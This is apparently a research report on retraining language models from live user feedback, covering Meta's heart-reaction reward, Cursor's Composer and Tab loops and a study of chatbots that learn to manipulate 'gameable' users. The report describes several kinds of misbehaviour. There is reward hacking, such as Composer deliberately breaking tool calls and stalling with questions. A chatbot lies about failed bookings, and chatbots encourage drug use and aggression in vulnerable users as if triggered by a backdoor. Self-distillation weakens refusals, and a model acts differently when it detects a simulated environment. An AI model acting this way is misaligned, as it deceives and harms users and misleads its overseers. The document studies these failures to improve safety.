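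The helpfulness scores are easier to interpret with the Bradley–Terry formula, which the researchers used to train that reward model. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where *r* is a reply's score. A gap of 0.25, the aggressive model's loss, corresponds to annotators preferring the baseline about 56% of the time. For the moderate model the figure is about 52%.

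Han and colleagues say that safety was maintained, but the rate of violations rose above the baseline by 1.4 points in the moderate model and 1.3 in the aggressive one, a relative increase of about a tenth. They give no error bars for these rates, so chance could explain some of the rise. Tripling the weight on P[Love] lowered helpfulness a good deal further but did not reduce safety any further.

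The weight on an engagement reward determines how much loss in other rewards it can offset. If a developer adds up the rewards as 0.7*H* + 0.3*S* + *wL*, a one-point gain in *L* (love) offsets a loss of *w*/0.3 points in *S* (safety), which is a third of a point at *w* = 0.1 and a full point at *w* = 0.3. Points on the two scales aren't comparable, so the developer has to find a tolerable weight by experiment. Meta's researchers also gave each reward its own prompts. The safety reward scored replies to adversarial prompts, while P[Love] scored replies to ordinary messages, so during training the safety reward never scored the conversations that P[Love] was shaping.

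The researchers compared the three models and judged that the moderate one had the best balance, with a small loss of helpfulness and no visible reward hacking. For future work, they suggested rewarding P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a model could not compensate for an unhelpful reply by earning love reactions.

### Goodbyes, and why a good predictor was a poor target

Training on heart reactions made the model more cheerful, and it used more exclamation marks. The share of replies that received a heart rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model also said goodbye more often. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to receive one as the average reply.

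The aggressive model learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was ending. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye in that turn and every turn after. The moderate model did not repeat its goodbyes, but in one sample it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

For every 100,000 replies, the aggressive model received about 28 more hearts and produced about 2,080 more goodbyes. If those goodbyes received hearts at twice the average rate, they would explain only about 2 of the 28 extra hearts. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone, and it is much harder to tell whether that was reward hacking or an improvement.

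P[Love] worked as a predictor here. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% in the two trained models, and the live heart rate rose too. But hearts are a poor measure of what a user needs. The correlation of 0.95 came from models that nobody had directly trained to earn hearts, and among such models a higher score may well accompany a better chatbot. Training on the score reinforces anything that raises it, including habits that were rare in the earlier models, and the old correlation doesn't show whether those habits make a chatbot better. A later section covers how this over-optimisation grows with the distance from the original model.

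The AUROC has a different limitation, because it compares replies from different conversations. P[Love] could score well partly by recognising friendly chats that are ending, but in training the conversation is fixed and the model can change only its reply. Han and colleagues tested this on a public dataset of paired replies. A reward model trained on only one reply from each pair was just 3% less accurate at ranking replies than one trained on full pairs. This is reassuring, but annotators had deliberately judged every pair in that dataset, while most Meta users never react.

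Even training that changes only a model's tone may make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained five models on them. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models' when users stated a false belief, and 11.9 points higher when users expressed sadness. Training three of the models on cold, direct rewrites instead did not consistently reduce accuracy.

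The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Meta used a different training method, so these figures don't apply directly to its models. But "love" reactions to Meta's models increased most in emotional conversations, where a similar loss of accuracy would matter a great deal. Han and colleagues report no measure of factual accuracy for their three models.

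### Learning from the next message

A heart reaction carries very little information. The user's next message can explain what was wrong, and the self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues learns from that message without a reward model. The method gives each token in the model's reply a positive or negative value, depending on whether the token looks better or worse in light of the user's message. To obtain these values, the software adds the user's message to the original prompt as a future message that should guide the answer. The live version trains the model after every user message, and the updated model writes the next reply.

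If a user asks for a more formal version of an email, for example, words such as "Hey" get strongly negative values. If the user changes the subject, the values stay close to zero and the model barely changes.

The benchmark gains described earlier came from conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. With randomly chosen conversations, the eight-billion-parameter model improved less on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 49.3 to 50.7, and fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on hard technical prompts. Models adapted much faster to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual replies, a smaller model beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

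One of the simulated users disliked filler praise and sycophancy, and the model learned to satisfy that user too, so the method has no built-in tendency towards flattery. The model that judged these comparisons had instructions to ignore factual correctness, so the results can't show whether honesty suffered.

Kleine Buening and colleagues ran only one check related to honesty, TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The score went from 36.6% to 36.5%. They ran no safety benchmark, and they warn that users could steer such a model towards unsafe behaviour.

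Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, tested safety in a similar setup. Their 14-billion-parameter model initially refused or safely answered all 20 harmful requests it was given. Simulated users praised the refusals, and the model repeatedly trained itself on that feedback. On a separate benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, the share it complied with rose from 31% to as much as 55% when the model wrote each reply before seeing any feedback, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm. The share rose to 64% in a variant where the model saw feedback first.

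Surprisingly, praise for refusing weakened refusals. The researchers suspect that any added text slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens, where much of a model's safety training takes effect, and that repeated training amplifies the shift. In related experiments with a fixed cue, larger models deteriorated more.

The setup was narrow. The model trained repeatedly on 20 harmful requests, and the researchers reported results from the point where misalignment was worst. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause misalignment, but harmless prompts that the researchers selected to cause it did. The experiment shows that a developer can't assume training is safe just because the feedback looks benign, but it doesn't show that ordinary conversations would cause misalignment.

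### Does richer feedback remove the bias?

Users may prefer agreement less strongly than the cases so far suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, measured how much replies agreed with the user in three datasets of human comparisons. People chose the reply that agreed with the user more only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points more often than the other reply, and the gap was often largest where agreement was justified.

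The gap seems to depend on how researchers asked for judgements. When a user made an unsound claim about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the reply they like. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from annotators in five countries to study diverse values. A "love" reaction in a chat app is closer to a Chatbot Arena vote.

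Self-distillation avoids asking for a judgement, but it depends on how the model itself responds to the user's message. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested base models and models that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Every post-trained model tested sometimes dropped an answer it had given when the user objected, while the base models largely did not.

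Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, giving that word a probability of 0.9, and the user insists that it is Sydney. If the model gives in when it sees the objection, the probability of "Canberra" might fall to 0.3. The learning signal is then log(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1, so training makes the correct answer less likely and teaches the model to please the user, even though nobody has pressed a button. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the prompt that contains the user's response. This might prevent the problem, but they have not tested it.

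Personalisation could add to the effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. Self-distillation trains a model to behave as if it had such context even when it doesn't, so it could make that extra agreement permanent. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026), which proposes a related method, describes in its ethics statement a possible feedback loop in which a model increasingly reinforces a user's existing views, including false ones.

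Written feedback can also mislead when the user doesn't want flattery. In *Learning through Discernment*, small shopping agents trained each night on attempts that a separate model had judged successful, based on simulated users' reactions. One version of that judge mistook polite thanks for success, and after the first night three of five agents had almost stopped buying anything. A stricter version, which required a clear verdict, kept four of five agents close to the best achievable score for two weeks, though their performance later declined.

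The stricter judge did not solve the problem in customer service, where simulated customers could not see whether the agent had completed their request. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Interpreting the messages better would not have helped, because the customers did not know the agent had failed.

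## Cursor's coding models, retrained every few hours

Programmers are better placed to judge an AI system's work than the simulated customers just described, because they can run the code and see whether it works. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has used its users' behaviour to retrain two models. Tab suggests the next edit while someone types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole tasks by reading files, changing them and running commands. Cursor announced in August 2026 that SpaceX had acquired it, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that the product is now called Grok Build.

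### When Tab should offer a suggestion

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows its suggestion, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions distract the programmer, and sometimes nobody could guess the next edit from the code on the screen, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing.

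One solution is a separate filter. In their account of Tab, Jackson and colleagues describe a 2022 analysis of the rival assistant GitHub Copilot, which used a small statistical model with 11 inputs to hide any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to train Tab itself to withhold bad suggestions, using the policy gradient. In the version of the reward that the engineers published, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

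$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so a model that maximises the reward shows the first and withholds the second. The same method works for any threshold *t*, with a reward of 1 − *t* for acceptance and −*t* for rejection.

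The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. The simple formula gives 0.70 to a closing bracket that people accept 95% of the time, but only 0.25 to ten useful lines that they accept half the time. Without a correction for size, training would favour the bracket wherever the model could offer either.

This training, which produced a new checkpoint every 1.5 to 2 hours, led to a model that Cursor announced in September 2025. The model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher accept rate. Assuming the same number of requests, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but rejected fewer. If the old accept rate was 30%, for example, rejections fell from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model showed. Cursor did improve what it set out to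 improve, but these figures don't show whether the accepted code was any better.

### Composer's loop and its evaluation gate

Cursor's Composer model learns mostly in simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's engineers run the model on coding tasks in copies of a real working environment and reward good solutions. Because programmers are much harder to simulate than computers, Cursor also trains the model on actual use, in a second stage called "real-time RL" that it described in March 2026.

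Each five-hour cycle starts with software in the editor turning programmers' actions into signals. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts the signals into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs a set of evaluations on the new checkpoint and deploys it if there is no significant regression.

The company has not published the reward. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview from spring 2026, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano says only that the team looks for signs that a user was happy or unhappy with the model's output. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe in more detail how Cursor judges changes to the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. One measure, the "Keep Rate", is the fraction of the agent's changes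 still in the user's code after fixed intervals. For another, a language model reads the user's next message, treating a move to a new feature as a sign of satisfaction and a pasted error report as a sign of dissatisfaction.

Jackson and colleagues report A/B tests of live training on Composer 1.5. Edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest and reported without error bars. The first two measures probably overlap with the reward, which was also the weakness of OpenAI's test of HH. Still, code that somebody keeps and builds on is better evidence than a thumbs-up, and latency doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

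The evaluation gate is the main published safeguard between updates. Its best-known component is CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from Cursor engineers' coding sessions. The median task changes 181 lines of code and has a description of only 390 characters, which makes CursorBench much closer to ordinary work than public benchmarks whose median fix is 7 to 10 lines. Cursor also tests for vague requests, unwanted edits, code quality and interruptions, but has not said which of these tests a live checkpoint must pass.

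Cursor also hasn't said how large a regression must be to block a release. At full speed, the loop could produce 33 checkpoints a week, so small losses could add up unnoticed, as in the earlier rollback example. If each checkpoint were 0.2% worse than the last, the model would be more than 6% worse after a week. A later section covers how to control error rates over many updates. Cursor's simulated training includes a KL penalty, but Jackson and colleagues mention none for the live loop.

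A gate is also less reliable if its test set has leaked into the training data. The Composer 2 report presents CursorBench as completely free of such contamination. Four months later, Cursor acknowledged in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an old snapshot of its code had accidentally entered the training data of Grok 4.5, a model it built with SpaceXAI. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, and Cursor left the benchmark out of its results. There is no sign that the leak affected Composer's live updates. Cursor has since reported scores on a newer version, CursorBench 4.1.

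Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that it then tries tricks it does not use in production. The evaluations also run in simulated environments, so a checkpoint could behave differently for real users than it did in them. Cursor reduces this risk by running its evaluations with a fixed copy of the production software.

### Why the data has to be fresh

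A five-hour cycle lets Cursor train on data that is fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues want this because the live signal is noisy and needs large batches even with fresh data, and older data would make it harder to use. They say older data also makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Suppose the agent asks a clarifying question on 10% of tasks, and those tasks go better than average in the records. An update based on those records makes the agent ask more often. If engineers keep training on the same records, each update raises the rate again, perhaps to 40%, and users end up answering questions they find pointless. Engineers can't see this problem in the old records because the old model never asked so often. With fresh data from the model at 15% or 20%, they would see the benefit shrinking.

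The noise arises because each request from a real user yields only one attempt. In simulation, engineers can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, which cancels out the task's difficulty. When a single attempt fails, the model may have acted badly or the task may have been hard, and only an average over a great many users can separate the two. According to Cassano, this means taking very large training steps, and processors sit idle while the data comes in.

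Live experiments also affect users, who have to clean up strange results that in simulation would only waste some computing time. Cassano adds that people will not use a bad model, so it will get no feedback. Live training can therefore only refine a model that is already good.

### Broken tool calls and the missing failures

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, short structured instructions that the harness carries out. At first, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. The model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid the negative reward.

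Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the chance of success is *q*. A genuine attempt then has an expected reward of

$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

For a hard task with *q* = 0.2, this is −0.6. A broken call removes the example, so it scores 0, which is higher than −0.6. The same is true of every task with less than a 50% chance of success.

This could happen without training ever rewarding a broken call. Examples with broken calls were discarded, so they had no effect on the weights. But the negative rewards made genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, some other actions had to become more likely. Broken calls were among the few alternatives that training never made less likely.

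The measured success rate would have risen while users got fewer completed tasks. For example, a model might have a 90% success rate on 60 easy tasks and a 20% success rate on 40 hard ones. If it attempts them all, it completes 62 out of 100. If it breaks its calls on the hard tasks, the records would include only the 60 easy ones, so its measured success rate would be 90%, but users would get only 54 completed tasks.

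Clinical trials suffer from the same bias when researchers drop the patients who leave. If 100 people start a drug, 40 stop because it makes them ill and 45 of the other 60 improve, an analysis of those who stayed gives a success rate of 75%, although only 45 of the original 100 are known to have benefited. Trial statisticians therefore try to keep everyone in the analysis, in the group they were assigned to, and a cautious analysis may count those who left as failures. Cursor now does something similar by including broken calls as negative examples. In the arithmetic above, a penalty of −1 removes the incentive to make broken calls. A penalty of −0.5 would not, because a broken call would still earn a higher average reward than a genuine attempt whenever *q* was below 0.25.

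Cursor's version of the problem is worse in one respect. A model under training will drift towards whatever keeps its failures out of the data, so the bias can grow with every update, whereas patients do not leave a trial to improve its results.

The same question comes up in simulated training, where some developers discard attempts that run past the maximum length. The Composer 2 report cites researchers who found that this made outputs grow too quickly, as expected if exceeding the limit carries no penalty. In small tests, Cursor's engineers saw no benefit from discarding these attempts and kept them.

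### Questions that cost nothing

The second hack was subtler because it exaggerated a good habit. Cursor wants the agent to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. But part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it began to ask questions to put off risky edits. Because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of interactions with an edit would have fallen steeply if the engineers had not stepped in.

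Jackson and colleagues don't publish the formula, but a simple version shows the problem. In this version, an edit that the user keeps earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 30% chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.4. If a question would raise that chance to 80%, asking first and then editing has an expected reward of 0.6, so the model should ask. If the answer would not help at all, asking still earns 0, which is better than −0.4. Each further question also earns 0, so the model can keep asking without a penalty.

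Tab also gets zero reward for showing no suggestion. This does no harm because the programmer simply keeps typing, but a programmer who asks Composer for a change and gets a question is still waiting for the change.

Penalising questions as harshly as broken calls would be a mistake, because some questions are useful. In this example, a penalty of 0.1 per question would be about right. Asking a useful question before the edit would still earn 0.5 in total, compared with −0.4 for making the risky edit without asking. On a clear request with an 80% chance of success, editing immediately would earn 0.6 and asking first only 0.5. Four pointless questions would lose the model 0.4, the same as the expected loss from the risky edit. Cursor says only that it changed the reward function and that this stabilised the editing rate.

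### Is every hack a bug report?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will notice when it isn't. Each attempted hack therefore becomes, in effect, a "bug report" on the training system.

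Evidence from Cursor's simulated training partly supports them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a codebase. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. The first trick works only because the deleted code left traces. When a user asks for a new feature, there is no deleted original for the model to find, so live training does remove some ways of cheating.

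The two live hacks support the claim less well. Both protected the model's reward while giving users something worse, so any annoyance users felt did not affect the reward in a way that corrected the behaviour. Engineers caught the excessive questions because they were monitoring how often the model made edits. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, and in a reward hack it does not. A hack does leave evidence in real use, but it becomes a bug report only if somebody is monitoring a measure that the training does not reward.

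User feedback is also more likely to catch harm that appears quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A crash will probably show up in that time, as an error report or a deleted edit. A security flaw may not show up for years, and until then the code works normally.

Composer might, for example, have two ways to write a login page, one secure and the other shorter but insecure. If users keep the secure version 80% of the time and the insecure one 85% of the time, because it is easier to read, then a reward of 1 for code they keep and −1 for code they don't gives the secure version an average of 0.6 and the insecure one 0.7. Training therefore favours the insecure version. If one insecure page in a hundred leads to a break-in within a year, and a break-in deserves a reward of −20, the insecure version's average should drop by 0.2 to 0.5, below the secure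 version's. But that information could take a year to arrive, and by then a five-hour loop could have produced about 1,750 more checkpoints.

Waiting longer for outcomes would catch more of these failures, but it would make the data older, and Cursor wants fresh data to avoid over-optimisation. Medical researchers face a similar choice between an early surrogate endpoint and a later outcome that matters more. Cursor could keep the fast reward and add separate checks for slow harms. *Bots for the last mile* (Lalkaka, September 2026) introduced two Cursor products that might help, one that looks for security flaws in a codebase and one that follows a change into production and flags regressions. Cursor could use their findings to test new checkpoints, independently of what users noticed.

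If unhappy programmers switch to a different model, later batches of data come from those satisfied enough to stay. This is the same dropout problem, but with users instead of tasks. Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group, which the next section covers.

### Live training since March 2026

Cursor's later reports contain more about detecting failures than about the live loop. Heule and Katz describe alerts on tool-call errors. Errors of unknown type always count as bugs in the harness, and they trigger an alert when their rate passes a fixed threshold. For expected errors, such as trying to read a file that doesn't exist, the system compares the rate with a baseline for each tool and model. Such alerts might have exposed the broken-call hack early, but a gradual rise in errors would be harder to catch if the baseline changed along with the model.

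For Composer 2.5, the engineers also changed how the model learns from bad tool calls. One bad call among hundreds barely affects the reward for a whole task. So they use a method close to the self-distillation of Kleine Buening and colleagues, but replace the user's message with a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of available tools. Because the developer writes the hint, a user's wish to be flattered has less influence on what the model learns.

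Cursor did not mention live training when it announced Composer 2.5. Grok 4.5 learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including programmers' interactions with agents, but these were stored records rather than live feedback. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes model-generated data, simulated tasks and wider safety testing, but does not mention live training either. So it is unclear whether Cursor still releases a new checkpoint every few hours. Cassano expected the time between releases to grow anyway, because agents now work on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues think feedback on such tasks will be rarer but clearer, because users will be judging a finished result.

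Other developers of coding tools have mostly described slower or more limited versions. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on individual Copilot users' interactions, including prompts, code snippets and feedback, unless they opt out, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models starting April 2026*. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub says acceptance rates rose in earlier tests with data from Microsoft employees. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor, used internal trials to adjust the training reward for its bug-finding agent, looking for instance at how soon people switched away after starting it. With internal trials, mistakes in the reward affect colleagues before customers, though colleagues may not behave like customers.

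The closest public imitation of Tab comes from RLinf, an open-source project for reinforcement learning. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a loop that trains a completion model on accepted and rejected suggestions, then runs an A/B test and deploys the new model if its acceptance rate is higher. Because the test measures the same thing as the reward, a model that had learned to offer only closing brackets could pass it easily.

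## An experiment with simulated users who can be manipulated

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor judged their updates largely by averages over many users, and an average can improve while a small group comes to serious harm. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2025) showed how training on user feedback can cause this. The researchers trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rated harmful advice highly. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while still treating everyone else well. The researchers call them *gameable users*, meaning users from whom a system can get positive feedback by harmful means.

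The main model in the 2024 setup was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already safety-trained. At the start, it behaved well in almost every kind of conversation the researchers tried.

### The training loop

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 130,000 openings for conversations, so that the chatbot never met the same one twice in a run. Each round of training then had five steps:

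1. The current chatbot answers a fresh batch of openings. In two of the four settings the conversation runs to a second turn, and another model writes the user's part.
2. A language model that plays the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. Software labels the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignores the rest. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
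4. A training method called KTO makes the thumbs-up replies more probable and the thumbs-down replies less probable. It does not need two replies to the same message, which suits real feedback, since users normally rate one reply at a time.
5. The updated chatbot starts the next round.

The score in the second step is an average over all the ratings the simulated user might give,

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,P(k)$$

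where *P*(*k*) is the probability that the model playing the user assigns to rating *k*. If it gives 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the score is 7.4.

The rounds continued until satisfaction stopped rising. The researchers then examined the checkpoint with the highest satisfaction, because a company would probably release that one. All the data was on-policy, as in Cursor's loop, but that does not help when users reward the wrong behavior.

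### Four settings

In the first experiments every user was gameable. The table gives average satisfaction, on the 1–10 scale, before and after training in each setting.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft and violence | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking failed | To lie about it, or talk the user out of booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
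| Advice on actions | A good mood after doing something risky | To leave out the risks | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse extreme views | 6.76 | 9.62 |

In the therapy setting, a simulated chef recovering from heroin addiction asked about taking a small dose before a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called it a great idea. In the booking setting, the tool always returned an error that only the chatbot could see, and the chatbot confirmed table and ticket bookings it had not made. In a third setting, users asked for advice because they were undecided about what to do. One transplant patient wondered whether to skip a dose of anti-rejection medicine, and the chatbot suggested taking a break. The simulated patient then reported feeling free and rated the next reply favorably.

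These replies contradicted the model's safety training, and KTO can only reinforce replies that the model happens to produce. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme, probably because even slightly softer warnings got slightly better ratings.

Some of the habits carried over to other settings. The chatbot trained only on advice about actions raised satisfaction in the booking setting from 2.91 to 7.68, because it lied about bookings too. Training on therapy talk raised satisfaction in politics to 9.56, almost as high as training on politics itself. But the chatbot trained on politics did slightly worse at booking than the original chatbot.

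### When only 2% of users are gameable

Users can't see a hidden booking error, so every user in that setting is gameable. It is much less plausible that every therapy user is gameable, since many people who ask for help value an uncomfortable truth. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Gameable users rewarded support for the harmful behaviour, and the others rewarded replies that helped them stop. Each message came with a short memory profile, whose "character traits" described gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

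Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated, the chatbot learned to give those users harmful advice while replying appropriately to the other 98%. In one example, a restaurant owner shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. The chatbot praised his courage and asked what caused his anger when his profile described him as receptive to feedback. But when the profile described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, the same chatbot told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell more often. Williams and colleagues add that the effect showed little sign of fading when even fewer users could be manipulated.

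The satisfaction scores explain why the chatbot targeted people instead of giving everyone the same bad advice. The version trained only on gameable users scored 8.61 with them but 1.42 with the others, who had given the original model 6.79. If a chatbot cannot tell users apart and a share *f* of them is gameable, harmful advice pays only when

$$8.61f + 1.42(1-f) > 4.30f + 6.79(1-f)$$

which requires *f* to be above about 55%. At 2%, harmful advice for everyone would earn an average of 1.56, against 6.74 for the original model. But a chatbot that can tell users apart gains from harmful advice at any share, because it gives that advice only to people who reward it.

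The model trained with 2% gameable users received satisfaction scores of 6.50 from gameable users and 7.14 from the rest. In a population with the same mix, average satisfaction would rise from 6.74 to 7.13. Gameable users account for only 0.04 of that 0.39 rise, so an engineer would see a modest gain that came almost entirely from well-treated users. Splitting the figures by group would not expose the manipulation, because gameable users' satisfaction rose by 2.2 points, more than anyone else's.

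### What an average can hide

If harm changes only in a share *f* of the population, the average changes by *f* times the change in that group. If the rate of harmful replies to 2% of users goes from zero to 100%, the overall rate rises by two percentage points. Suppose the company could measure well-being on a ten-point scale. If those users lost five points while everyone else gained 0.2, the average would still rise by about 0.1. A cap on average KL divergence can also hide large changes in a small group, as a later section shows.

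Clinical trials have the same difficulty. A drug might lower blood pressure by 10 points in 98% of patients and raise it by 30 in the 2% who carry some genetic variant. The average effect would be a 9.2-point drop, which looks like a success, and a trial that gave the drug to 1,000 people would include only about 20 carriers. Statisticians look for such effects by comparing subgroups, but they have to limit the number of comparisons and preferably choose them in advance. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, chance alone would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

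Harm is harder to detect for a chatbot developer than for a researcher in the imaginary trial. In the trial, the drug raises blood pressure in the patients it harms, so a researcher who thinks of the right subgroup will find the problem. But in the experiment, the measured outcome improved for the users who were getting harmful advice. The right subgroup can also be impossible to guess, since the results were similar when the groups' profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour.

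Reading conversations is a better way to find harm than averaging ratings. If 2% of therapy conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 of them at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one. But if only 3% of all conversations resemble therapy, a reviewer who reads 100 from the whole service has a 6% chance of finding one of these. Reviewers therefore need to concentrate on sensitive topics. They also need to see what the system has stored about each user.

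### Safety data that improved only the test scores

A common precaution is to mix safety examples into the training data. The researchers tried this with two public collections of human judgements about harmful and harmless replies, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, using them for up to 75% of the data. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but had little effect in therapy conversations.

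It did improve scores on standard tests. Two were public tests of sycophancy. One measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user hints at an answer. The other measures how much the model's feedback on a piece of work changes when the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it. A third test measures how often at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

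| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

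The model trained with safety data looks much safer than the original, but it still encouraged users' harmful wishes. The model that targeted 2% of users is practically indistinguishable from the original.

The tests missed the change partly because their prompts contain nothing that marks a user as gameable, so they never triggered the behaviour. They also measure different behaviours, and a chatbot that resists a wrong hint in a quiz can still lie about a booking. The safety data probably had a similar limitation, since it taught the model to behave well on prompts like those in the collections, while training still rewarded it for misleading gameable users.

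Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches a model to harmful behaviour. An attacker normally plants a backdoor on purpose, but here ordinary personalisation produced one, with a user's character traits as the trigger.

### Filtering the training data with a judge

The researchers had higher hopes for a filter, in which GPT-4o-mini read each conversation before training and vetoed those where the chatbot behaved harmfully. They tried giving it a general instruction, giving it a list of principles, and having it score harm from 1 to 5, with a veto above 2. They also tried using vetoed replies as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and using the harm score and negative examples together did not combine their advantages. In an October 2024 talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*,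 Carroll said that filtering reduced harm somewhat in therapy talk, only slightly in booking, and not drastically elsewhere.

The filter failed in two ways. In therapy talk and politics, the judge caught most of the harmful replies, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. According to the researchers' post, which has the same title as the paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, users still preferred the slightly worse replies among those that passed, and the model extrapolated from that preference.

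Suppose a model's replies initially score between 1 and 2 on the harm scale, and users give higher ratings to those closer to 2. The judge vetoes none of them, so training moves the model towards 2. Some replies then score 3. The judge vetoes these, which removes them from training but doesn't train the model to avoid them. Users still rate the remaining replies near 2 above those near 1, so training keeps pushing the model towards more harmful replies. In therapy talk, the share of vetoed conversations eventually reached almost 100%.

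Cursor had also discarded its agent's broken tool calls, and fixed the problem by counting them as failures. That remedy was not enough here, perhaps because software can recognise a broken call with certainty, while a judge cannot be as certain about harm. Removing every harmful example is therefore not enough. A developer would also have to make sure that users do not consistently prefer the slightly more harmful of the acceptable replies, which is much harder to check.

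In booking and advice on actions, the judge often failed to detect the harm. It could read the tool's error messages, and its instructions defined hiding errors from the user as deception. With the filter in place, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and began discouraging people from booking at all. For example, one user wanted a film festival pass but was unsure about reading subtitles. When the ticket search failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested watching a shorter film first. The user would eventually have discovered a lie about a ticket, but might never suspect this advice.

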